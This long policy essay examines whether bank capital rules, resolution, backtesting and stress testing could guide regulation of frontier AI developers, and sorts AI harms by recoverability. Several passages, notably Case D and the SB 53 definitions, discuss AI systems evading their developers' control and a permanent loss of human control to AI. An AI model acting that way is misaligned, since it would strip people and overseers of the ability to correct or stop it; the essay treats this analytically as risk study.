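# Irreversible AI catastrophe and the limits of financial buffers

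## How bank capital absorbs losses

Prudential regulation is the rules and supervision that governments use to try to keep financial firms solvent and the financial system working. Its main tool is capital, the part of a firm's funding that belongs to its owners and takes losses first. Some loans go bad, so the rules require a bank's owners, who profit from lending, to put in enough of their own money to cover ordinary losses, rather than leaving them to the bank's customers.

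Several writers now propose applying this idea to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of the harms they consider resemble a bank's losses in being large and costly but repairable. Others, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of human control over an AI system, could exceed what any company, insurer or government could pay for. Some might be irreversible, so that no amount of later spending could undo or compensate for them. How far bank rules can help with such harms depends on what bank capital does, which a simple numerical example can show.

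### A bank with 8 of capital

Suppose a bank has assets worth 100, mostly loans. It funded them with 92 of deposits, which it owes to its customers, and 8 of capital, which came from shareholders or from profits the bank kept. Capital is what the bank owns minus what it owes. Farag, Harland and Nixon warn in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer, that it can be misleading to think of capital as something a bank "holds" or "sets aside". Capital is a form of funding, and the bank has already lent it out along with the deposits.

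| | Before any loss | After a loss of 5 | After a loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| Owed to depositors | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Owners' capital | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Shortfall for depositors | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose borrowers fail to repay 5. The bank still has more than enough to pay its depositors the 92 it owes them. The owners bear the whole loss, which is over 60 per cent of their stake.

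Suppose a bank with assets of 100, debts of 92 and capital of 8 loses 10. It now has only 90 to meet its debts, so its capital is gone and it is insolvent. An insolvent bank's assets no longer cover its fixed liabilities, and it typically fails, according to Money and Banking's *A Primer on Bank Capital* (2014). The last 2 of the loss falls on the depositors, unless deposit insurance or a government rescue covers it. The owners, who took the risk, lose 8 whether the bank loses 10 or 50, so the size of any loss beyond the bank's capital makes no difference to them.

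### How much capital a bank must have

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for bank capital, which its members write into national rules. The current standards, Basel III, followed the financial crisis of 2007–09. Most of their requirements compare capital with risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier assets more heavily. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements*, updated in July 2026, lists examples of the American weights: 0 per cent for US government bonds, 50 per cent for most first mortgages, 100 per cent for most exposures to companies, and 150 per cent for unsecured loans more than 90 days overdue.

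If the bank in the example has 20 in government bonds, 40 in mortgages and 40 in company loans, its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 20 + 40 = 60. Its capital of 8 is then a little over 13 per cent of its risk-weighted assets.

The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* sets the minimum for common equity, meaning ordinary shares and retained profits, at 4.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets, and the minimum for total capital at 8 per cent. It adds a capital conservation buffer of 2.5 per cent, which brings the usual target for common equity to 7 per cent. A bank that falls into the buffer can go on lending as normal, but it must keep some or all of its earnings instead of paying them out as dividends, share buybacks or discretionary bonuses. Just below 7 per cent it must keep 40 per cent of them, and at or below 5.125 per cent it must keep everything. The Committee expects banks to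 use the buffer from time to time, drawing on it in bad years and refilling it from the profits of better ones.

If the loss of 5 falls on the company loans, risk-weighted assets drop to 55 and capital to 3, a ratio of about 5.5 per cent under these rules. The bank's only capital is common equity, so its ratio is above the common equity minimum but below the 8 per cent required for total capital. The American rules class such a bank as "significantly undercapitalized". It may not pay dividends, must send regulators a plan for restoring its capital within 45 days, and can expand only in line with that plan. Regulators can also make it sell new shares. These restrictions apply while the bank is still solvent and could repay every depositor. Much of the value of a capital rule is that it lets regulators act after a serious loss but before a fatal one.

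The interval exists only if the measurements are roughly right, and risk weights can be wrong. According to the Congressional Research Service, banks before 2008 held highly rated mortgage-backed securities partly because they paid more than other assets with the same risk weight, and the securities then lost far more than expected. Regulators therefore also apply a cruder leverage ratio, which compares capital with assets and ignores risk.

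### Debt that takes losses after a failure

Different types of regulatory capital absorb losses at different stages. *Definition of capital in Basel III* (2019), a short summary from the Bank for International Settlements, describes common equity as "going-concern" capital because it absorbs losses as they occur, while the bank stays open. Tier 2 capital, which consists largely of long-term debt that ranks behind the claims of depositors and other creditors, is "gone-concern" capital. Its holders lose money only once the bank has failed, when the authorities can write the debt off or turn it into shares.

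If the example bank replaces 10 of its deposits with such debt, it has 82 of deposits, 10 of debt and 8 of capital. A loss of 10 again wipes out the shareholders. This time the authorities write off 2 of the debt and convert the other 8 into shares, which leaves the bank with assets of 90, deposits of 82 and new capital of 8. The lenders have lost a fifth of their claim, and the depositors can use their accounts as before. This is a simple case of resolution, the orderly takeover and winding-up of a failed bank while its essential services continue.

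The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, built a separate standard on this idea. The rules announced in FSB (2015) required the world's largest banks to have capital and eligible debt worth at least 16 per cent of their risk-weighted assets from 2019, and 18 per cent from 2022. The aim was to let such a bank fail without putting public money or the rest of the system at risk. Gone-concern debt settles in advance who will pay for a failure, but does nothing to prevent it.

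### One year in a thousand

Banks lose money on some loans every year and can predict the average loss fairly well. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) defines this expected loss as the probability that a borrower defaults, multiplied by the amount outstanding at default and the share of it that the bank never recovers. If one borrower in a hundred defaults, and the bank loses 40 per cent of what each defaulter owed, the expected loss is 0.4 for every 100 lent. Banks treat that as a cost of doing business and cover it through interest rates and provisions. Capital absorbs losses in years when they run far above the average.

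To size it, the Committee chose a very bad year, one so bad that losses should exceed it only once in a thousand years. For a one-year loan to a large company, the capital requirement per unit lent is:

K = LGD × N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)] − PD × LGD

PD is the probability of default, and LGD is the share of a loan lost if the borrower defaults. R measures how closely borrowers' fortunes follow the state of the economy. N is the standard normal distribution function, and G is its inverse. The term in square brackets turns an average default rate into the rate for a one-in-a-thousand bad year. With the figures above, and the Committee's own formula for R, an average default rate of 1 per cent becomes roughly 14 per cent. The bank would then lose about 5.6 for every 100 lent. It already expected to lose 0.4, so it needs about 5.2 of capital.

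The Basel Committee does not require banks to hold enough capital to survive losing their entire loan book in a single year, because it judged that holding capital against so unlikely an event would be economically inefficient. Its standard is that capital should cover a year's losses with 99.9 per cent probability, a high level chosen partly to allow for errors in banks' own estimates. Supervisors who apply this standard to a thousand banks should still expect about one to fail in an average year. Because borrowers tend to get into trouble together when the economy turns down, these failures will be concentrated in bad years.

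The protection was weaker than the formula suggests. Kiema and Jokivuolle (2013), in a Bank of Finland discussion paper, pointed out that only a quarter to a half of the capital required under Basel II, the predecessor of today's rules, had to be truly loss-absorbing. They estimated that this part would be enough to cover losses with a probability of 95 to 99 per cent, which implies that an average bank might fail as often as once in twenty years. Basel III raised both the amount and the quality of required capital, but policymakers can still change the requirements. Since 2025 American regulators have issued proposed and final rules that, according to the Congressional Research Service, would on balance reduce the capital that banks must have.

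### Borrowing the idea for AI

Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, describes in detail how six Basel III tools could apply to AI companies. Just as banks need more capital for riskier assets, developers would need more testing and more independent audits for riskier models. "Systemically important" AI companies would face stricter requirements, as the largest banks do. A bank's living will, its plan for its own orderly failure, would become a plan for shutting down a dangerous model. Mehta also proposes requirements that tighten when capabilities surge, compulsory disclosure, and a government unit with enough technical expertise to check companies' claims. The buffers in this proposal are scores for a model's reach, testing and robustness that trigger tighter controls, and no money backs them.

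Mehta presents the scheme as a voluntary pilot and acknowledges where the analogy with bank capital fails. A bank's capital is calculated from its accounts, and an auditor can check it, but there is no such calculation for "AI capital". A central bank can still supply large amounts of liquidity when bank buffers fail, whereas no comparable remedy exists once a misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, has spread.

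Other writers focus on bank supervision. Teams of officials monitor a single large bank all year, may demand almost any document, and use their own judgement about what to investigate. Advocates of continuous supervision want the same for frontier developers. They argue that a company can learn to satisfy a fixed reporting form, and that inspections timed to product launches would miss dangers that arise while a developer uses an unreleased model internally. Such supervision is expensive, but only a handful of companies would need it. Its best-known weakness is capture, in which officials who spend years with one firm come to adopt its views. Of the ideas borrowed from banking, supervision depends least on money, because an official with the power to delay a model does not need to know what the harm would have cost.

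The most literal adaptation of bank capital rules to AI appeared on an online forum in 2026, where a former trader proposed that AI companies hold capital in proportion to the risk that their models are misaligned. The illustrative scale ran from 1–3 per cent of revenue from the model's output, for narrow models with formally verified limits, to 20–35 per cent or more for opaque and autonomous ones. Investors would mark down companies that had to hold more capital, which would reward safer designs. Basing the charge on revenue is a weakness, because a developer can train a dangerous model before it earns anything, when the charge would be close to nothing. A reader raised a more basic objection, that people who worry about misalignment mostly fear extinction and lost livelihoods, and only secondarily financial loss. The proposer agreed that those harms matter more, but defended the charge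 as probably the only means of pressure available to policymakers.

### What bank capital takes for granted

That exchange touches one of four assumptions that come with bank capital wherever anyone takes it.

Bank capital absorbs losses by subtraction, which assumes that the loss can be expressed in money. The bank's loss of 5 can be subtracted from its capital of 8 because both are in the same unit. A harm that nobody can price cannot be subtracted from capital.

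Bank capital also relies on the assumption that losses are finite. A bank can lose no more than it owns. A banking crisis may do much wider damage to the economy, but supervisors can estimate a bank's own losses in a very bad year and set its buffer accordingly.

Someone outside the failure must also survive to pay. In the example, the lenders take their loss and become the new owners. In other cases, a deposit insurer, a central bank or a healthier competitor may pay. Even the standard of one year in a thousand makes sense only if the other banks and their supervisor still exist the following year.

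Finally, regulators have to be able to learn from the failure. The Basel Committee estimated the correlations in its formula from supervisors' records of companies that had defaulted, so the quality of the formula depends on having enough past failures to study. The rules also improved in response to failures. According to the BIS, the crisis of 2007–09 showed that definitions of capital varied widely between countries and that banks disclosed too little about their capital. The Committee published Basel III in response in December 2010.

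## Why bank rules depend on surviving failure

The Basel Committee was created in response to a bank failure. On 26 June 1974, the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a medium-sized bank with a large foreign exchange business, at 4:30 p.m., when it was still mid-morning in New York. Several banks had already paid Herstatt in Deutschmarks that day and never received the dollars it owed them in return. According to Citéco's *Collapse of the Herstatt Bank in Germany*, lending between New York banks seized up, and several other institutions came close to collapse.

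Franklin National Bank in the United States failed the same year. According to the BIS, the two collapses led the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, the main industrial countries, to create the Committee. The economist Charles Goodhart finds in his history of the Committee that the governors were mainly worried about turmoil in the currency markets, and less about which country should supervise a bank's foreign offices. In 1975 the Committee agreed a "Concordat" that divided supervision between home and host authorities, so that no foreign branch or subsidiary would escape it.

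### Rules written after failures

American law changed in the same way a decade later. Continental Illinois, then one of the country's ten largest banks, had bought about a billion dollars of energy loans from a small Oklahoma bank that failed in 1982. When large depositors rushed to withdraw their money in May 1984, the federal deposit insurer promised to protect every depositor and creditor, including those owed far more than the insured limit, because it feared that other banks would fail too.

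The savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made long-term mortgages, failed more slowly. Around 1980, interest rates rose far above what their old fixed-rate mortgages earned, and many became effectively insolvent. Supervisors loosened the accounting and capital rules and let them stay open. Owners with nothing left to lose then used insured deposits to make riskier loans. This is an example of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. More than a thousand associations failed between 1986 and 1995, and taxpayers paid over $120 billion.

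In 1991 Congress responded to both episodes with one law. Because supervisors had waited too long with the savings associations, the law required them to act in steps as a bank's capital falls, and it set the 45-day deadline for a capital plan. Because the deposit insurer had protected everyone at Continental, the law also required it to deal with each failed bank in the cheapest way, unless the failure threatened the whole system.

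The international rules also grew out of crises. The Basel Committee traces its first capital standard, the 8 per cent minimum of 1988, to the Latin American debt crisis, which made it more worried that large banks' capital was shrinking as their risks grew. After the 2008 financial crisis, it added the leverage ratio and its first liquidity requirements, one of which makes banks hold enough cash or easily sold assets to get through 30 days of stress. In 2017 it limited how far banks could use their own models to reduce their capital requirements, because many investors and officials had stopped believing banks' reported capital ratios at the height of the crisis.

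Silicon Valley Bank, with about 210 billion dollars of assets, failed in March 2023. It had invested much of its deposits in long-dated bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 9 March customers withdrew 42 billion dollars, about a quarter of its deposits. A 2018 law had raised the size at which the stricter rules applied, so the bank did not have to meet the full 30-day liquidity requirement. It also did not have to subtract most of its unrealised bond losses from its regulatory capital. The authorities used the exception in the 1991 law to protect all of its depositors. That July, American regulators proposed raising capital requirements for large banks and ending the exemption for unrealised bond losses at banks with over 100 billion dollars of assets. Banks opposed the proposal, and regulators never adopted it as drafted. Since 2025 the regulators have moved towards lower requirements.

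Rising interest rates ruined American lenders twice in about forty years. Surviving a failure gives regulators a chance to repair the rules, but they may learn the wrong lesson or undo the repair once the memory fades.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, argue that regulators mostly could not have repaired the rules before the worst crises. A typical rich country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, and the details differ each time. Before 2008 regulators had an enormous amount of data, but they learned only afterwards that the figures that mattered were those on the slices of subprime mortgage securities that banks had kept for themselves, where the risk models were worst.

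This argument is partly true by construction, because a weakness that supervisors fix in time never causes a crisis and so is missing from a history of failures. Such a history exaggerates how much supervisors depend on failures to learn. It still shows that four successive groups of experts, with full access to the banks' books, missed the weakness that mattered until a bank had failed or was about to.

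### Counting the days a model was wrong

The mathematics also relies on failures being survivable, most clearly in the rules for banks' trading. Since the late 1990s banks have been able to use their own models to work out how much capital their trading needs. Each day the model produces a loss limit, which the bank's losses should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A supervisor cannot tell from a single day whether the limit is right, so the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) has banks compare each day's limit with that day's result and count the breaches over the latest 250 trading days, about a year.

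If the model is right, losses should breach the limit on 1 per cent of days, or 2.5 times a year on average, though chance will produce more breaches in some years and fewer in others. Up to four breaches put the model in a green zone, where the supervisor normally does nothing. Five to nine put it in an amber zone, where the bank's capital requirement rises unless the bank can show that the model is sound. Ten or more put it in a red zone, where the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty, raises the requirement automatically and tells the bank to start improving the model at once. Under the 1996 rules, the requirement was at least three times the model's estimate of a bad ten-day loss, and the multiplier rose to four in the red zone. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, in force since 2022, has the same zones with different multipliers.

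Treating each day as a separate draw, the Committee calculated how often models of different quality would produce each number of breaches. Its figures give these chances of landing in each zone:

| Share of days the limit really covers | Average breaches in 250 days | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
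| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The test is good at passing accurate models and catching very bad ones, but poor at judging those in between. A model that fails twice as often as it should has a 44 per cent chance of passing without any questions, and one that fails five times as often as it should stays out of the red zone in about one year out of five. The Committee acknowledged that no single cut-off would catch most faulty models without also rejecting many sound ones, so it used three zones.

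Even this modest power depends on the bank surviving its model's mistakes. A supervisor can judge a model faulty after ten breaches because the bank survived the first nine. The limit covers one ordinary bad day, and the bank's capital is several times larger, so a breach seldom threatens the bank. Breaches also happen often enough to count. If they happened once in a lifetime, or if the first one destroyed the bank, the supervisor could not correct the model in this way.

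### A loss too rare to test

Both difficulties apply to capital for loans. It is set to cover a loss that should occur once in a thousand years, and each year gives one result instead of 250. A supervisor would have to wait 2,500 years for the same average of 2.5 breaches.

Shorter records provide the supervisor with very little evidence. Suppose a bank has never exceeded its limit in 50 years. If the limit is accurate, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure each year, the chance of such a clean record is about 95 per cent. If the limit is ten times too weak, the chance is still about 61 per cent, so the record would barely distinguish the two cases. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a thousand with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 years without a breach. Only very poor limits can be detected much sooner. If the true rate were once in twenty years, the upper end of Kiema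 and Jokivuolle's estimate for the rules before 2008, a clean half-century would have a chance of about 8 per cent.

Watching a thousand banks for one year is no substitute for watching one bank for a thousand years, because banks do not fail independently. Recessions hit them together, as the Basel Committee's formula assumes. For this purpose, a year in which a thousand banks face the same economy is much closer to one observation than to a thousand.

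Before it wrote its capital formula, the Basel Committee had concluded in *Credit Risk Modelling* (1999) that testing credit models to the standard it applied to trading models would need "an impractical number of years of data". Its researchers surveyed 20 large banks in ten countries and found none with a formal programme for checking its estimates of unusually large loan losses. The report also cited a 1998 study by Nickell, Perraudin and Varotto, who ran two common types of credit model on large portfolios of international bonds. Over ten years, losses exceeded the models' limits several times as often as predicted. That test was possible because bonds, unlike most loans, have market prices.

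Regulators got around the problem by splitting the calculation. Banks may estimate the inputs, such as the share of borrowers who default in an average year, and supervisors can check those estimates against thousands of ordinary defaults. The Committee itself wrote the formula that extrapolates from an average year to a catastrophic one, and nobody has tested that formula directly. The Committee therefore relies on stress tests, which it requires banks to run, as well as on the high confidence level.

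### When nobody remains to learn

When a bank fails, its supervisor and competitors, not the bank itself, learn from the failure and apply the lesson to the remaining banks. This cannot happen if the failure also removes everyone who could have learned from it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential risks* (2002) that ordinary risk management fails when the whole of humanity is at stake. He called a risk existential if the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". People learned to live with epidemics, poisonous foods and industrial accidents by suffering them many times, and their institutions and instincts reflect that experience. Nobody can learn from extinction in this way, so a policy of waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and doing better next time cannot work.

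A bank supervisor can learn that a limit was too weak by watching other banks fail. Nobody can learn about extinction this way, because any observer will find no past extinction, whether the danger was tiny or large. A long, uneventful past is therefore weak evidence that a new danger is small.

Bostrom's argument is sound for the events that meet his definition, but the definition is narrow. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that it is needlessly strict because it leaves out disasters that cause suffering across the whole planet but leave survivors. The narrowness is useful for the question of learning, because governments lose the chance to learn altogether only in terminal catastrophes. After an engineered pandemic that killed millions, they could still investigate and rewrite their rules, as they did after 2008, although nobody would choose to learn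 that way.

Even there, the argument rules out only learning from the catastrophe itself. Engineers can still learn from experiments, from theory and from smaller failures with similar causes. Bostrom argues that they must rely on these from the start, with no chance to correct them against the final outcome. How much smaller failures reveal about a larger one depends on whether both happen in the same way, which is hard to know in advance with a new technology.

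### Guarding against what has never happened

Bank regulation offers a partial reply, since it also protects against events that no bank has experienced. In a stress test, the supervisor or the bank writes down a scenario, such as a deep recession with a collapse in house prices, and works out whether the bank's capital would survive it. The Basel Committee's 1999 report describes this as judging capital against the scenario whatever its probability, so nobody has to estimate how rare the event is. About half of the surveyed banks claimed to run such tests in 1999, mostly without a formal procedure. In 2009, during the financial crisis, American supervisors tested the 19 largest banks against a recession worse than most forecasters expected, and told ten of them to raise about 75 billion dollars in total.

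A stress test protects only against what its designers think of. The Federal Reserve published its main scenario for 2023 a few weeks before Silicon Valley Bank failed, and in that scenario interest rates fell. The bank was not yet due to take the test, but the scenario would have missed the rising rates that ruined it. Supervisors also need past recessions to estimate how many borrowers default when unemployment rises by a given amount. The further a scenario goes beyond anything on record, the more its results depend on guesswork.

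Plain equity needs even less foresight, because it absorbs a loss whether the cause is bad loans, a flooded data centre or an unforeseen fraud. Allen (2024) bases a proposed reform on this in *Reinventing Operational Risk Regulation for a World of Climate Change*. The Basel Committee added rules for "operational" losses, those from failed systems, people or outside events, after a trading scandal destroyed Barings Bank in 1995. Allen argues that rules built on measured losses do not suit cyberattacks, extreme weather or software faults that spread between systems, because nobody can put reliable probabilities on them and past losses are a poor guide. She proposes that banks fund themselves with more equity, without fine adjustments for risk, and that supervisors take a larger role, including studying near misses. She accepts that this may make banks less efficient in the short term.

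Wang (2024), in *How AI Challenges Prudential Regulation*, argues that it is hard to decide how much more equity banks and insurers should hold when they use AI models to estimate their risks. If nobody can measure how wrong a model may be, nobody can calculate the extra capital that would cover its errors, and a very cautious guess could make useful investments unprofitable. Wang is right that no formula can set the amount. This is a smaller problem for Allen's proposal than it seems, because a legislature can choose a ratio by weighing its cost against the protection it provides, as it does with many safety margins.

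Plain equity can absorb a bank's losses without regulators having to estimate how likely they are, because a bank can lose no more than it owns. A bank funded entirely by its owners would have no depositors to repay, however much its loans and investments lost. Regulators therefore know the worst case for the bank's balance sheet even when they don't know how likely it is. But an AI system that helped someone release a dangerous pathogen could harm people who had never dealt with its developer, and the size of the developer's balance sheet would not limit how many.

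## Sorting AI harms by whether society could recover

Anyone who has to decide which AI harms a financial buffer could handle can start by asking three questions about each harm.

Money can compensate the victims of an AI harm if their loss has a price and they are alive to receive the payment.

AI harms can be sorted by whether they would leave intact the institutions that pay for harm and correct its causes, such as insurers, courts, regulators and governments. Almost all of these institutions survive a bank failure, so bank rules can rely on them.

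Recovery depends partly on whether anyone can still stop the cause, because the harm may continue even if the damage so far is modest. Unlike a faulty service that a developer runs on its own computers, a virus spreading from person to person can't be switched off.

If the answer to all three questions is yes, a large enough buffer like a bank's could in principle deal with the harm. If any answer is no, money alone cannot.

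### Four cases

In Case A, a company sells an AI service that processes payments for thousands of businesses. A faulty update causes errors for several days, and the customers lose 2 billion dollars. They know roughly what they have lost, the courts are open, and the company can withdraw the update.

In Case B, an AI system that helps run an electricity network fails. Several regions lose power for weeks, at a cost of 200 billion dollars. Money can repair most of this damage if somebody has enough, although a blackout that long would also kill some people. Engineers can disconnect the AI system.

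In Case C, a small group uses an AI model to make and release a pathogen that kills a million people. Covid-19 killed several times as many, and governments and courts kept working. Payments could help the sick and the bereaved but could not reverse the deaths. Withdrawing the model would not stop the disease, so health authorities would have to contain it.

Case D is human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control to AI systems. Extinction would leave nobody to pay or be paid. After a permanent loss of control, many people might still be alive, but no court or government could enforce a judgment against the systems in charge. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the AI developer's October 2026 share prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

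| | Size of the loss | Can money compensate the victims? | Do the institutions survive? | Can anyone still stop the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: failed AI service | $2 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Case B: infrastructure failure | $200 billion | Mostly | Yes | Yes, with effort |
| Case C: AI-assisted pandemic | About $14 trillion, as a valuation | Only the survivors | Probably | Only slowly |
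| Case D: extinction or permanent loss of control | No meaningful figure | No | No | No |

The order is one of severity. How likely each case is, and who could pay for it, are separate matters.

### What 14 trillion dollars measures

The figure for Case C comes from the value of a statistical life, which American agencies use to weigh the costs of a safety rule against its benefits. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay an average of 100 dollars to reduce their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in this example is 10 million dollars.

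The current official figures are higher. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US health department's central estimate as $14.1 million, so an average person would pay about $141 for the same small reduction in risk. The transport department's figure for 2025 is $14.2 million, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated). At $14.1 million each, a million deaths come to $14.1 trillion. With the health department's low and high estimates, the total ranges from $6.6 trillion to $21.5 trillion.

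The number is useful for decisions made before the harm occurs. If a safety rule reduced the chance of Case C by one percentage point, a cost-benefit analysis would value that reduction at about 141 billion dollars, so even an expensive rule could be worth adopting.

The value of a statistical life is not a price at which anyone would agree to die. The EPA says it does not measure what people would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. It also does not estimate the bill that would follow a pandemic. Courts usually base damages for a death on what the survivors have lost, such as the dead person's income, and the costs of treating the sick and closing businesses would be additional.

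Case C also stretches the method. The EPA's rules typically reduce people's yearly risk of dying by at most 1 in 1,000, while a million American deaths would be about 1 in 340 people. If the deaths were spread across the world, the American figure would overstate what many of the victims would have paid, because people with lower incomes can pay less for safety. Kearsley's estimates rise in step with real earnings for the same reason. Using one figure for everybody is a reasonable moral choice, but the total then no longer measures anyone's willingness to pay.

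The method fails completely for Case D. Multiplying $14.1 million by about eight billion people gives roughly a thousand times the world's annual economic output. Nobody could pay that sum, and it leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later.

### What the law counts as catastrophic

California's Senate Bill 53, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above 500 million dollars. In the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars of property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does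 at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition does not count a fall in share prices as a loss of property. It also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than another such model.

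The first version of New York's law instead barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* describes as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops the ban and defines catastrophic risk as California does. A bipartisan draft of a federal law uses nearly the same definition, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported in June. The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI.

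All four cases are far above the thresholds, so what usually decides whether the definition covers them is how the harm came about.

Case A probably does not qualify. It involves twice the required sum, but a faulty update to a payment service is not one of the three listed acts. The case would qualify if the model had stolen the money without human oversight.

Whether the definition covers Case B depends even more on the cause. It covers a model that attacks the electricity network on its own, but not one that misjudges how much power a region needs. As worded, it also excludes an attack that human hackers plan and direct with a model as their tool, because expert-level help counts only when it is for one of the four kinds of weapon.

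Case C involves 20,000 times the required number of deaths, so it is covered unless the developer could show that the model only repeated information that was already public. A sudden extinction caused by a system that had escaped its developer's control would also be covered. A permanent loss of control that killed or injured few people and destroyed little property would not be, because evading control is one of the listed acts but does not count as harm in itself.

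Neither state's definition depends on whether society could recover. An incident that seriously injured 51 people and one that ended humanity would both count as catastrophic and would trigger the same duties to plan, publish and report. Developers may set several tiers of risk in their own safety plans, so a company could separate recoverable from unrecoverable harms itself. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a law meant to collect evidence. A single low threshold suits that purpose, but it is a poor guide to which harms money could deal with.

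Whether anyone can stop the cause also depends partly on law. According to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a 2024 California bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2026 he asked state agencies for recommendations on emergency shutdown, among other things. In November, Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that the state had proposed legislation that includes ways to respond to emergencies. These are still proposals, and a shutdown order would work only on copies of a model controlled by someone within the state's reach.

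### Weights that nobody can recall

A harm can be large but reversible, like Case A, or it can start small and be impossible to reverse. The clearest example of the second kind is the spread of a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

Some developers publish their models' weights, and others may have theirs stolen. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor its use, block abusers, repair its safeguards or withdraw it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses these powers over a copy once someone has downloaded it. Whoever holds the copy can retrain it for another purpose, remove its safety features, connect it to other software and pass it on without the developer knowing. The *International AI Safety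 Report 2026* (2026) concludes that nobody can withdraw all the copies and that developers cannot make users install a repaired version.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes methods for tracing an altered copy to its original model, and for hiding a watermark in the weights that survives some changes. Determined users can defeat both, but the methods make anonymous misuse harder and help investigators find its source after a model's release. They may help a court decide who should pay, but they can't be used to recall the released copies.

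Spreading the weights of a weak model is just as irreversible as spreading those of a strong one, but much less dangerous, because irreversibility matters in proportion to what the copies could do. Publishing weights also has benefits, such as private use, independent checks by researchers, versions for languages that big companies neglect, and less dependence on a few suppliers.

The reporting rules take little account of this. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and New York's law has the same wording. A developer whose most dangerous model was stolen would not have to report the theft as such until somebody was hurt, and by then copies might have spread widely.

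### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Case D suggests a single terrible event, and many writers on extreme AI risk have described it that way. The philosopher Toby Ord explicitly treats an existential catastrophe as one decisive event rather than a combination of bad ones. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one. On the accumulative view, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society until a further shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

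Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040. Personalised propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, attackers can reach power grids through insecure household devices, mass surveillance has destroyed trust in government, and machines have eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others worse. For example, people who have lost their jobs and trust nobody are easier to manipulate, and a frightened government watches them more closely. Society partly recovers at times, but each recovery leaves it more fragile.

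This thought experiment shows that such a path is coherent, but not how probable it is. Kasirzadeh does not try to locate the critical threshold, and without knowing where it is, it is hard to tell a society that is becoming fragile from one having a bad decade. Ord could also reply that the final shock is still the decisive event. But regulators would have to act differently under the two accounts, because stopping the final shock would do little if the next one could have the same effect.

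Under the accumulative account, each disruption before the collapse might end with the victims compensated, the institutions surviving, and the immediate cause stopped. A regulator who examined only one incident at a time would then answer yes to all three questions each time until the collapse. The partial recoveries could even reassure supervisors who had learned from banking that a failure they survive is a chance to repair the rules. A regulator also has to ask the questions about the whole series of incidents, and above all whether the institutions are as strong after each incident as before it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require this, since they count only the harm from a single incident.

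### A case that people sort differently

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model slightly less capable than the best. Criminals use copies of it for fraud and computer break-ins that cost their victims 50 million dollars a month. After 40 months the losses total 2 billion dollars, the same as in Case A.

Supporters of open release could put this next to Case A, because each loss can be measured in money, insurers and courts still function, banks and software companies improve their defences, and the public has had the benefits of an open model. Critics could answer that nobody can stop the cause, so no payment would settle the losses for good, and that someone may later retrain a copy or give it better tools and do something much worse. Someone persuaded by Kasirzadeh might add that constant fraud could wear down people's trust in payments and in each other, a loss that the monthly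 total leaves out.

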